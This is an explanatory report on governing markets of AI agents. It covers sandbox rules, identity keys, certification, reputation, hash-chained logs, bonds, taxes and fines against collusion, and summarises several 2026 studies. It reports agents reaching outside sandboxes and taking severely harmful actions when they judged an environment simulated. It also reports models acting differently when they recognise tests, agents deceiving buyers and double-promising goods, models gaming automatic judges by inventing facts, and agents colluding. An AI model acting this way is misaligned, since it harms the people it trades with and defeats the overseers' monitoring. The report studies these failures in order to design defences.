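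Telling models what type of sandbox they were in and giving them six rules made them 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. One rule told the agent to stop and say so if it needed something it had not been given. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points, but removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A tool for reporting weaknesses also helped. With the rules, the tool and an automatic check on actions all in place, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. A market operator could adopt these measures cheaply, but they work only on agents that are inclined to follow instructions, and an outside company might not run its agent with the operator's wording.

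Models' growing ability to recognise tests is another reason for caution. In Anthropic's general audits of behaviour, which are separate from the sandbox tests, researchers look inside the model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. A model that suspects a test might behave better, which would make the 3.1% figure too low. The PyPI incident suggests the opposite could also happen, with an agent taking more risks because it believes nothing around it is real. When Anthropic simulated that incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos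 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the result doesn't show what they would have done on the real internet.

### Starting with narrow markets

Agents already work on the open internet, and it is hard to see how anyone could now move all of that activity into a controlled market. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim to know how. They propose starting by comparing market designs on narrow tasks, and hope to find designs that could later support a wider network.

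A market that only produced financial reports would be a reasonable candidate for separation. It could read from a few databases, make no payments and release nothing except finished documents. If 1,000 agents worked in groups of four and each group completed one report an hour, reviewers would have to approve 250 documents an hour instead of 60,000 actions. Forty-two reviewers could then spend ten minutes on each report, and many clients would want a person to read it anyway. The reviewers' workload falls because the task has few consequential outputs, which would not be true of a market for negotiating purchases, for example.

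Starting small also postpones the collective action problem, because one company can decide how permeable its own market is. Wider use would probably need outside pressure. *Virtual Agent Economies* anticipates that entry requirements may differ by sector, with agents for high-risk work having to pass through a sealed environment first and agents for low-risk work going straight to a permeable one. A bank or hospital could impose such a requirement on its suppliers without waiting for the rest of the economy.

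Success in a narrow market would be weaker evidence about the case that most worries Tomašev and colleagues. A few dozen kinds of specialist agent working on company accounts are unlikely to add up to general capability, so the market's gates would not have been tested against a collective that could look for ways around them across many fields at once.

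## Admitting agents: identity, certification, reputation and records

An agent market needs rules for which agents may enter, what they may do and when they must leave. Tomašev and colleagues propose a series of checks. Suppose a software firm has an agent, Agent C, that extracts figures from company filings, and wants it to work in a market for financial reports. The firm proves its own legal identity and registers a cryptographic identity for the agent. Agent C then takes safety tests and registers a role that determines which data and tools it can use. As it works, it builds a reputation and leaves records, and the market can bar it for serious misconduct.

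### A key and an owner

Agent C's identity consists of two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that the market lists in a central directory. Agent C signs its messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signatures are genuine. The directory entry also names the agent's verified legal owner. The same owner is responsible for any helper agents that Agent C creates, so every action can be traced to a person or company that a court could hold liable.

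A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but it is weak evidence of which agent did. The firm could run a thousand copies of Agent C under one key, or replace the underlying model and keep the key. It could also register the same agent under many keys. A thief with the private key could sign as Agent C, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials that had leaked online.

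Hardware could make it harder to steal an agent's key or swap the model behind it. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes running agents in a protected area of a processor, which can hold the key and certify which program is running. However, Ruan writes for the NetX Foundation, whose plan relies on its own digital token, and illustrates the design with a hypothetical case rather than a trial.

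### Identity schemes in 2026

Many of the technical parts already exist. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US standards institute, recommends two that companies can use now. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password, and SPIFFE gives each piece of software in an organisation its own identity. Newer standards build on these. WIMSE covers software that works across several systems, and Transaction Tokens would carry a user's authorisation along a chain of agents and help narrow it at each handover. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards, is looking at credentials that tie a consumer's agent to the consumer, but this work is at an early stage.

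According to NIST, people commonly share their passwords with agents, so a service may be unable to tell an agent from its user. Many agents also use long-lived access keys that work for anyone who obtains them, and developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and short-lived credentials.

Governments and industry groups have mostly produced guidance so far. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), a post on design principles, followed in October. The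 Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its own guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts abroad recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

Adoption lags behind this activity. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the identity infrastructure that agents depend on "is still maturing in its use and deployment". In August, the US government had no unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

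Most of these schemes help an organisation manage its own agents or help a user delegate access. An agent market would need a directory that covers competing companies and names a verified owner for each agent. The nearest effort may be that of GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers. *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organisations building trust systems for agents. The number of registrations alone would be a poor measure of a directory's quality. Ruan reports that more than 770,000 agents had registered on the social network Moltbook, but only about 90,700 were active in the first three weeks studied.

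### What a certificate covers

Before admission, Agent C would have to show that it withstands hostile inputs and sudden changes in its surroundings. An authorised overseer would also have to be able to stop it and any work it has delegated to other agents, and to restart it safely after a false alarm. Tomašev and colleagues want common standards for such tests, formally verifiable certificates for agents that pass, and periodic retesting as the tests improve.

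An agent that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If Agent C failed at random 1% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, but it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 jobs. Real failures are also less random than this, since an attacker can look for the inputs that cause them, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The certificate also applies only to the version that was tested. A new model, a changed instruction or an extra tool can change how an agent behaves. If every change requires a new test, owners will put off improvements, including security fixes. Exempting small changes requires someone to decide which ones qualify.

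### Why unsafe agents can undercut safe ones

Safety checks take computation and time, which puts careful agents at a disadvantage if clients cannot tell them from careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In Akerlof's example, buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and drives the price down further.

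Suppose that two agents offer the same financial report, and that an error in it would cost the client $50.

| | Safe agent | Unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing a report | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| Chance of an error | 1% | 10% |
| Client's expected loss from errors | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Production cost plus expected loss | $10.50 | $13.00 |

The safe agent is the better choice overall, but it has to charge at least $10, while the unsafe agent can charge $9 and still profit. A client that cannot tell them apart picks the cheaper one and bears an average total cost of $14. Clients can't treat a high price as a sign of safety, because the unsafe agent could also charge $10 and make a $2 profit on each report. Safe agents therefore lose business until they leave the market or drop their checks.

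Now suppose the safe agent can get a trusted certificate that adds $1 to the cost of each report. It charges $11, and the client's expected total cost is $11.50. With the unsafe agent, the client's expected total cost is $13, even if that agent cuts its price to its own cost of $8. Clients would pay up to $12.50 for the certified report, so the safe agent can cover its costs.

The certificate need not be perfect. If a share *q* of certified agents are unsafe, the client's expected total is $11.50 + $4.50*q*, which stays below $13 if *q* is less than a third. But a certified unsafe agent makes $2 on each $11 report, while a safe one only breaks even. The certificate's value therefore gives unsafe agents a reason to cheat on the tests and puts commercial pressure on whoever runs the tests.

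Certification helps here because the client bears the loss. If the report instead misled outside investors, the client would have less reason to pay $11 rather than $8. The market would then have to require the certificate for entry or charge for the harm. Tomašev and colleagues favour certificates that earn a higher price, but acknowledge that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

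In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) describe a related problem that better information would not solve. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, some captains out of compassion and others for fear of a fine. Ten carry on and return with a catch. Everyone in the harbour knows what happened, but the crews that turned back still have no fish, and Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They expect well-behaved agents to face the same disadvantage against agents with different values or none, because agents have no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to restrain them. They want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the alignment of each model.

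In the story, boats that ignore the warning gain an advantage because buyers are assumed to take fish from any boat. A harbour that refused their catches would remove that advantage, and a market that admits only certified agents has much the same effect. However, uncertified agents could still offer lower prices outside the market. The size of the advantage in practice also depends on how often misconduct is profitable.

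### What a role allows

Once certified, Agent C registers as a document reader. The market's software then lets it open company filings but not move money or run code. The same role might carry different permissions in different markets. Tomašev and colleagues would also withhold details of the monitoring systems from every agent, so that none could learn to evade them. They would allow high-stakes actions only when suitably certified agents request them.

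A role backs up certification by limiting the damage Agent C can do if the tests missed a fault. But Agent C could misreport revenue without exceeding its permissions. Permissions also tend to grow, because adding access solves an immediate problem while removing it risks breaking something. NIST warns that even an agent with narrow access may look for abandoned credentials to get more, and that users who see too many permission requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

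Delegation creates another gap. Suppose a client authorises Agent A to read one company's filings, while Agent C's role allows it to read every company's. Agent A could get around the client's restriction by asking Agent C for the other filings. To prevent this, the market would have to check the client's original authorisation as well as Agent C's role. Standards such as Transaction Tokens are meant for this purpose.

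### Thirty days in a simulated marketplace

The best evidence on how agents treat strangers in a market comes from *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which simulated an online marketplace for second-hand goods. The researchers ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents running on the same model. The goods came from a public sample of eBay items. Agents could search, bargain, arrange deliveries, rate one another and report misconduct. The researchers instructed the agents to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and protect personal information.

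The simulator recorded who owned each item and its true condition, so the researchers could compare sellers' claims with the facts. A language model judged the messages. The table counts the failures of each type that were completed in the three markets, excluding those that were only considered or attempted without success.

| Failure | Example | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
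| Overstated condition | Listing a "good" phone as "like new" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Item not owned | Listing a phone the seller does not have | 28 | 17 | 37 |
| Double promise | Promising one phone to two buyers | 141 | 144 | 65 |
| Early confirmation | Confirming a delivery before it is due | 88 | 321 | 49 |
| Breach of privacy or off-platform dealing | Giving out a phone number or asking for payment elsewhere | 49 | 8 | 76 |
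| Unsupported reputation | Claiming 200 top reviews on a profile with none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 306 | 490 | 229 |

Depending on the market, 32% to 54% of agreed deals were completed but involved at least one failure. Many of the failures look more like poor bookkeeping than dishonesty. The marketplace did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so sellers had to keep track of their own promises. A rule that put the item on hold would prevent most cases of a seller promising the same item to more than one buyer, whatever the seller's reputation.

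Wang and colleagues then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran the same 20 agents on one of five models for another week. The agents kept their personas, goods and trading histories. Under the ordinary instructions, 15.4% of their agreed sales were confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or its condition had been overstated. When the researchers added instructions to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. It rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5.

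This is strong evidence that a certificate has to cover the agent's instructions as well as its model. A test of GPT-5.4 under ordinary instructions would have missed most of what it did under hostile ones. A trader's first-month record would also have given buyers no warning, because the record stayed the same when the model or instructions changed.

Pressure had a smaller effect. When the agents had to complete several deals within a few days, attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107. But agreed deals also rose, from 1,457 to 1,921, and the extra deals alone would account for more than half of the increase in attempts.

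The experiment also partly tests Bariach and Law's argument. Average earnings rose from $20 a week per agent under ordinary instructions to $33 under the instructions to exploit others, mostly from selling items the agents had never held. The researchers recalculated earnings assuming that any buyer who inspected an item before confirming would notice a problem and refuse the sale. This gave $17.65 and $18.18, so the advantage of cheating nearly disappeared. Inspection may work less well for a financial report, where finding an error can take as much skill as writing the report.

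### Building and spending a reputation

An agent's reputation reflects what it does after it has been tested and admitted. Clients might rate Agent C after each job, and the market could give agents with good ratings access to larger jobs. Ratings alone may not be enough. In all three *BazaarBench* markets, failures kept occurring during the last ten days even though agents could rate and report one another. Wang and colleagues did not vary the rating system, so it may still have prevented some failures. Agents do seem to have ignored crude boasts, since none acted on the 282 unsupported claims about reputation that reached them across the three markets.

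An owner can build a good record and then exploit it. Let *V* be the extra profit an established agent expects to earn compared with a newcomer, *c* the cost of a new identity and *G* the gain from one betrayal. If discovery leads only to the loss of the identity, betrayal pays when

*G* > *V* + *c*.

If *V* is $2,000 and *c* is $100, for example, it pays to steal anything worth more than $2,100. A market can respond by limiting how much it entrusts to each agent, or by making the owner deposit a bond. The limit has to cover all of an agent's copies together. A human trader can rarely cheat many clients at once, but a hundred copies of an agent could each steal $50 from a different client before the first complaint arrived.

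One owner can also fake an agent's reputation. If an owner's ten agents each rate the other nine favourably, they produce 90 good ratings without doing any work for outsiders. The market could ignore ratings between agents with the same owner, but it would have to know when apparently separate companies belong to the same person. Tomašev and colleagues ask for a reputation system that resists such false identities and manipulation, and meeting that requirement depends more on the legal check at admission than on the cryptographic one.

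Agents could also judge each other from experience. Anthropic tested this with an agent that received reports from four scouts, one of which lied. The agent had ten to fifteen decisions to learn whom to trust, and was not told that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar when two other scouts contradicted it. Across three kinds of task, newer models generally came closer to the results of an ideal listener that knew whom to believe.

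The liar in this test was relatively easy to catch because it lied throughout and others could see some of the same facts. If an agent reported honestly until a large sum was at stake, the others would have no earlier contradictions to learn from. Specialists also often report information that no other agent can check. If only Agent C can read a confidential filing, Agent A cannot compare Agent C's figures with anyone else's.

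A shared reputation system would let Agent A use other clients' experience, which the agent in Anthropic's test lacked. But as Anthropic points out, an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will", so it is unclear what a reputation describes. A reputation attached to the key remains after the model changes, while one attached to the model lets a careless owner benefit from other owners' good conduct. Attaching it to the legal owner gives that owner a lasting reason to care about it, but clients learn less about any particular agent.

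### What a tamper-evident log can show

Reputation and expulsion both depend on reliable records. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a log in which entries can be added but never changed, with each entry linked to the one before it by a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing the text almost always changes the hash.

In a simplified version of the chain, each new fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the new entry's number and seven times the previous fingerprint. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the calculation starts from zero. Suppose that someone later changes the number in the first entry from 40 to 50.

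| Entry | Number recorded | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Costs | 31 | 11 | 81 |
| Profit | 9 | 86 | 76 |

Anyone who kept the final fingerprint, 86, can recalculate the chain and see that something has changed. With this rule, it would be easy to find other numbers that also produce a final fingerprint of 86, but real hash functions make that practically impossible.

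The protection depends on someone other than the operator holding an earlier fingerprint. If the operator has the only copy, it can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint that follows. Sending the latest fingerprint to several independent organisations every hour would limit undetected changes to the last hour's entries.

A hash cannot show that an entry was true when an agent wrote it. If Agent C misread revenue as 50 and recorded that, the chain would preserve the mistake. The log also omits anything agents do elsewhere, such as leaving messages in a service meant for installing software, as OpenAI's agents did.

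To trace a harm to its cause, an investigator would need an intact log in which each entry identifies the entries it relied on. The investigator could then work back from a faulty report through Agent D's analysis to Agent C's figures. There may still be no single cause. Agent C may have misread the filing, Agent D may have overlooked an implausible result, and Agent A may have failed to ask for a check. The investigator could test whether each error mattered by rerunning the job with that error corrected, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity incidents. For this, the log would have to preserve each agent's model version, instructions and full input, which companies may be reluctant to share with a market that includes their competitors.

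Agents should probably not have free access to the records either. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating they saw in a shared record, sometimes even when the record showed that a reviewer had rejected it. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict access to their proposed databases of incidents and weaknesses to vetted people and designated monitoring systems.

### Barring an agent

If the records show that Agent C has knowingly falsified figures, the market revokes its credentials, freezes any bond and flags its past transactions for investigation. Tomašev and colleagues want this to happen quickly and automatically. Acting quickly limits the harm, but it also gives rivals a reason to make false accusations, so the agent's owner would need a way to appeal.

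Revoking a credential works only where someone checks for the revocation. If a credential lasts an hour and a gateway doesn't consult the directory before it expires, an agent that acts once a minute could take up to 60 more actions after its expulsion. The market also has to stop Agent C's helpers and find the reports that used its figures, because revoking its key does neither.

If Agent C is expelled, the firm may apply again with a renamed copy. Barring the firm would prevent this unless it set up a new company, but would also remove its other agents, which may have done nothing wrong. If the fault lies in a model that many firms use, expelling Agent C leaves the same fault in the agents that replace it. The market could suspend every agent that runs on that model, but this would stop much of the market's own work.

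## Prices, taxes and penalties for agents

Expulsion removes an agent only after it has done harm. A market operator can also try to make harmful conduct unprofitable, so that even an agent that seeks only earnings has a reason to avoid it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charges for harm done to others, small taxes on each interaction, bonds that an owner forfeits for misconduct, and contracts that pay only after an AI judge approves the work. Each requires the operator to measure something, and agents can profit by distorting the measurement.

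### Charging for harm

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that an action does to others. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate it with a shared database that agents search for background text. An agent that fills the database with unchecked summaries or near-copies of existing entries makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive. Under their scheme, software would compare each new entry with the existing ones and set a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information.

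Suppose a near-copy of an existing text adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each later search, and agents will make 50,000 searches. The total harm is $5, so the operator charges a $5 fee to add the text. An agent that gains $2 by adding it would do so if it were free, but not for $5. An agent that gains $8 would pay the fee, and the market as a whole would be $3 better off. The advantage of a charge over a ban is that the operator does not need to know what the text is worth to the agent that adds it.

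The operator does need to know the harm, and similarity is only a rough substitute for it. An agent could reword a copied claim so that the software no longer recognised it, or add original nonsense. It could also rush to post obvious facts so that its rivals pay the duplicate fee. The fee would also discourage redundancy that is sometimes useful. If two agents independently read the same revenue figure in a filing, the second reading is evidence that the first was correct. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy can be desirable, and say that wider use of such fees would require ways to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

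### A small tax on every interaction

A tax on each message or transaction is much easier to calculate, since the operator only has to count them. The idea comes from proposals to tax financial transactions to discourage very rapid trading. Agents can send messages for almost nothing, so they might negotiate by brute force, query a service constantly or probe it for weaknesses. In Anthropic's experiment with a crowded job queue, agents sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. A tax of a tenth of a cent per request would have cost them $2,400, or about $20.50 per accepted job. An agent that needed only ten requests would have paid one cent.

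The tax also applies to useful messages, such as Agent C asking whether a filing gives revenue in thousands or millions. Agents already fail to pass on information that other agents need, and a tax would give them a reason to share even less. They could also reduce their tax by packing several requests into one message or by using channels the operator does not monitor for message counts.

### How large a bond must be

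Before an agent takes on a high-stakes job, it would have to place a bond in escrow, where neither side can spend it. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

Let *g* be the gain from misbehaving, *p* the probability that the overseer detects it, and *B* the bond. If the agent keeps the gain either way, misbehaving earns it an average of

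*g* − *pB*

more than honest work does. Misbehaviour stops paying when *B* is at least *g*/*p*. With a gain of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection, the bond must be at least $10,000. If the operator can also confiscate the gain from agents it catches, the minimum falls only to $9,000, because nine out of ten still get away with it.

If the overseer wrongly penalises 1% of honest jobs, a $10,000 bond costs honest agents an average of $100 a job. Wrongful penalties also weaken the deterrent, because an agent risks its bond even when it behaves. If *f* is the share of honest jobs that the overseer penalises, the bond has to be at least *g*/(*p* − *f*) to deter cheating. The table shows the effect of better detection when *g* is $1,000 and *f* is 1%.

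| Chance of detecting misconduct | Minimum bond | Average loss per honest job |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11,111 | $111 |
| 25% | $4,167 | $42 |
| 50% | $2,041 | $20 |

If the overseer penalises honest and dishonest work equally often, no bond is large enough.

Better detection helps honest owners, but whoever runs the checks may prefer heavier penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that screens applicants, some of whom cheat. Any two policies with the same product of detection and penalty deter the same cheaters, but too heavy a penalty drives away honest applicants. In the model, a mixture of detection and punishment is best for society, but the firm has an incentive to move towards the maximum penalty.

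Some experimental evidence suggests that frequent, mild penalties work better than rare, severe ones. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to earn high scores from an automatic judge. Random audits replaced the judge's score with a more reliable one and fined the model if the judge had overrated its answer. The researchers varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product constant. When 2% of answers were audited, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% with no audits. When 20% were audited and the fine was one tenth as large, the figure was 71.4%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to rare, huge fines making the training signal erratic. An agent that could work out the expected fine before acting might respond the same way to both policies.

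Clients and agent owners can also exploit a bond. A client who receives the $10,000 whenever a complaint succeeds has a strong reason to complain about a $50 report. Paying the money into an insurance pool removes this incentive, but real victims must then claim from the pool. A dishonest owner can look for jobs where the gain is unusually large or detection is unusually weak, so a bond based on the average job will be too small for them. An agent that does 50 bonded jobs at once also needs $500,000 in bonds, which small firms may not be able to afford.

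### Paying when an AI judge approves

A smart contract is a program that releases payment when certain conditions are met. It can check by itself that an agent stayed within a computing limit, but not that a financial summary is accurate. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that an AI judge read the work and the contract and return a pass or a fail. A fail would block the payment and alert the overseers. Independent bodies would provide the judges, which would have to pass strict performance tests and be protected against manipulation.

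A contractor has an incentive to produce whatever the judge mistakes for quality. Wang, Du and colleagues trained models using two automatic judges, neither of which could check facts. One judge rewarded confident detail, so models trained on its scores invented information about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests, compared with 83–95% before that training. The other judge rewarded signs of diligence, so models learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67–98% of plain factual questions unanswered, compared with 10–21% before. These models were all small (one to two billion parameters), and better judges might be harder to fool.

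A buyer that judges the work it pays for profits from a harsh verdict. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market of this kind with 25 agents running on five models. Each agent had one of five skills and could buy and sell work such as data analysis and document editing. Sellers submitted sealed bids, and the buyer chose one, inspected the result, and paid between half and all of the bid. On a $10 bid, the seller was sure of $5, and the buyer kept whatever it withheld of the other $5. Each experiment lasted 24 rounds and was run ten times.

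Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures. For mediocre work, which scored above zero but below half marks, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). Buyers also underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Trade still produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after computing costs, as when agents did their own tasks.

Liu and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions and some of the market's rules. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce payment problems. When agents could see a trading partner's model family, they traded much less with other families, and quality did not improve. Removing the poorest agents six times as fast lowered quality and wealth. The researchers report no comparison of the half-price guarantee with other payment rules, so it is unclear how much a neutral judge would help.

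### SWARM, a simulation of market rules

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested several of these measures in a simulator called SWARM. It assumes that every interaction is either good or bad, but that an overseer can only estimate which. The estimate starts from a score *x* between −1 and 1. Progress on the task counts for 40% of the score. The need to redo work, objections from checkers, and the other agent's engagement count for 20% each. The probability that the interaction was good is

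*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*x*)).

The harm score for a market, which Aiersilan and Savitt call toxicity, is the average of 1 − *q* over all accepted interactions. Even a perfect interaction has a *q* of 0.88, so the score cannot fall below 0.12.

The agent that starts an interaction receives

*θS* − *τ* − *c* − *ρE* + *wr*.

Here *S* is the expected value of the interaction, *qs*⁺ − (1 − *q*)*s*⁻, where *s*⁺ is the benefit if the interaction is good and *s*⁻ the loss if it is bad. *E* is the expected harm to others, (1 − *q*)*h*, where *h* is the size of the harm. The agent keeps a share *θ* of the value, pays *τ* to its partner and *c* in taxes and penalties, and bears a fraction *ρ* of the harm. The last term adds its reputation, *r*, times a weight, *w*. The partner's formula is the same, except that the partner keeps the remaining share and receives *τ*.

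In a market where *s*⁺ and *h* are 2, *s*⁻ is 1 and the agents share equally, an interaction with a *q* of 0.75 has an expected value of 1.25, so each agent gets 0.625. The expected harm is 0.5. If *ρ* is 1, each agent pays that 0.5 and is left with 0.125, before any other terms.

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios, each with five to ten agents and 20 periods of 15 steps. They also varied one rule at a time. They ran each setting five times with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages at both ends of each rule's range.

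| Rule | Range tested | Harm score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136.2 to 72.4 |
| Chance of an audit | 0% to 50% | 0.299 to 0.300 | 111.9 to 106.7 |
| Reputation lost each period | 0% to 30% | 0.292 to 0.303 | 117.7 to 108.2 |
| Fraction of harm charged to each agent | 0% to 100% | 0.315 to 0.315 | 262.1 to −67.5 |

None of these rules made the market safer. The tax lowered welfare and slightly raised the harm score. Audits made almost no difference, and letting reputations fade made both welfare and the harm score slightly worse. Charging agents for harm cut total welfare from 262 to −67 without changing the harm score.

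The agents followed scripts, so these charges could reduce their balances but could not change how they worked. An honest agent's progress on a task varied randomly around 0.8 and an opportunist's around 0.4, however much either had paid. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge this limitation. It also undermines their suggestion that audits may need heavier penalties to change behaviour, since no penalty could have improved a scripted agent's work.

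The fall in welfare also comes partly from how welfare is calculated. When *ρ* is 1, each of the two agents pays for all of the harm, so together they pay twice its cost. When *ρ* is 0.5, together they pay exactly its cost, and welfare is 97. The calculation also counts every charge as a loss, although an operator could return the money or use it to compensate victims. If we subtract the harm itself and treat the charges as transfers, welfare is about 97 at every setting.

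Aiersilan and Savitt's main result, that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without improving safety, comes from comparing two markets that differed in more than their rules. Welfare was 181.4 in the market without rules and 108.5 in the strict one, and both had a harm score of 0.300. The market without rules had five agents, while the strict one had seven, including an extra opportunist and an agent designed to cause harm. The benefits and costs of interactions also differed. Changing only one rule gives a fairer estimate of its effect. Within the strict market, the 10% tax lowered welfare by about 20%, from 136.2 to 108.5.

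In companion runs, a market that adjusted its standard for accepting interactions did better than one with a fixed standard at every level of charge for harm, so the acceptance rule may have mattered more than the charge. When the market combined the adaptive standard with a charge, the harm score fell by 34%, and welfare at the full charge was 137% higher than with a fixed standard. Some of these runs used agents that could learn to improve after a rejection. In another companion run, a 15% tax lowered welfare from 165.1 to 140.0 and left harm unchanged.

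In a companion case study, a simulated agent cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions and kept passing every pass/fail test, although graded measures showed its work getting worse, which matters for contracts with a pass/fail judge. Aiersilan and Savitt also connected SWARM to language models. GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market with deceptive traders, and hostile instructions had no statistically significant effect on older Claude models. These tests show that SWARM can score language-model agents, but they did not vary prices.

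Charges can have different effects when agents can change their strategies. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) looks for strategies that no household in a simulated economy would want to abandon. With a charge for social costs, the economy kept both farming and fishing, whereas without it everyone ended up in the same activity. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play workers who adjust their labour to the tax rate. Changing the rate also changes how strongly workers respond, so a planner has to keep recalculating the best rate. An operator that charges agents for redundant text would probably also have to keep recalculating the fee as they learned to avoid it.

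### Fines against collusion

The best evidence that penalties can change how language-model agents behave comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two agents ran competing firms that made the same two products. Each round, they chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk, but they could divide the market by each making mostly one product. Some specialisation is normal because each firm could make one product more cheaply, so the researchers measured how far it exceeded the level expected from independent competitors.

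They compared markets with no rules, markets where each agent's instructions forbade collusion, and markets with enforced rules. In the markets with enforced rules, a program monitored public data on quantities and market shares. It first warned a suspicious firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could finally suspend it. Two clean rounds earned a credit that reduced the penalty. The rules are in a public file, which a regulator could inspect without seeing any agent's code. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues explain the theory in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026).

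Each arrangement ran 90 times, using three models and the three possible pairings of different models.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, but collusion between two GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models but did not prevent it from starting, since 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

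Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the result to incentives, using a condition much like the bond formula: the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost must be at least as large as the extra profit from collusion. But the program also sent each firm a notice every round with its current status and advice on how to recover, including to "diversify across commodities". An agent could have followed this advice without comparing the fine with the profit. Testing notices without fines, and fines without advice, would help separate the two effects.

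The program also looked for the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to measure success, so agents could have learned to make a more even mix of products while still keeping output low and prices high. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines. The study does establish that warnings, fines and advice together changed what the firms produced, which SWARM could not test.

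### Eight sets of rules in one marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared more kinds of rule. Each of 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 could make one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each it consumed, so both sides gained from a fair trade. But an agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. The agents were told to care only about their own total.

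The market ran for 200 rounds under each set of rules. Scripted cheaters began to arrive after round 50, and by the end they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table gives the points earned by the average honest agent.

| Rules added to ordinary communication | First 50 rounds, no cheaters | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator that can carry out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
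| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| No added rules | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| A court that hears complaints for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish other agents | 189 | 685 |

When both traders hand a deal over to the mediator, both must deliver, so neither can cheat. The mediator charged no fee, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades. Automatic fines, adapted from the collusion experiment, did slightly better than no added rules.

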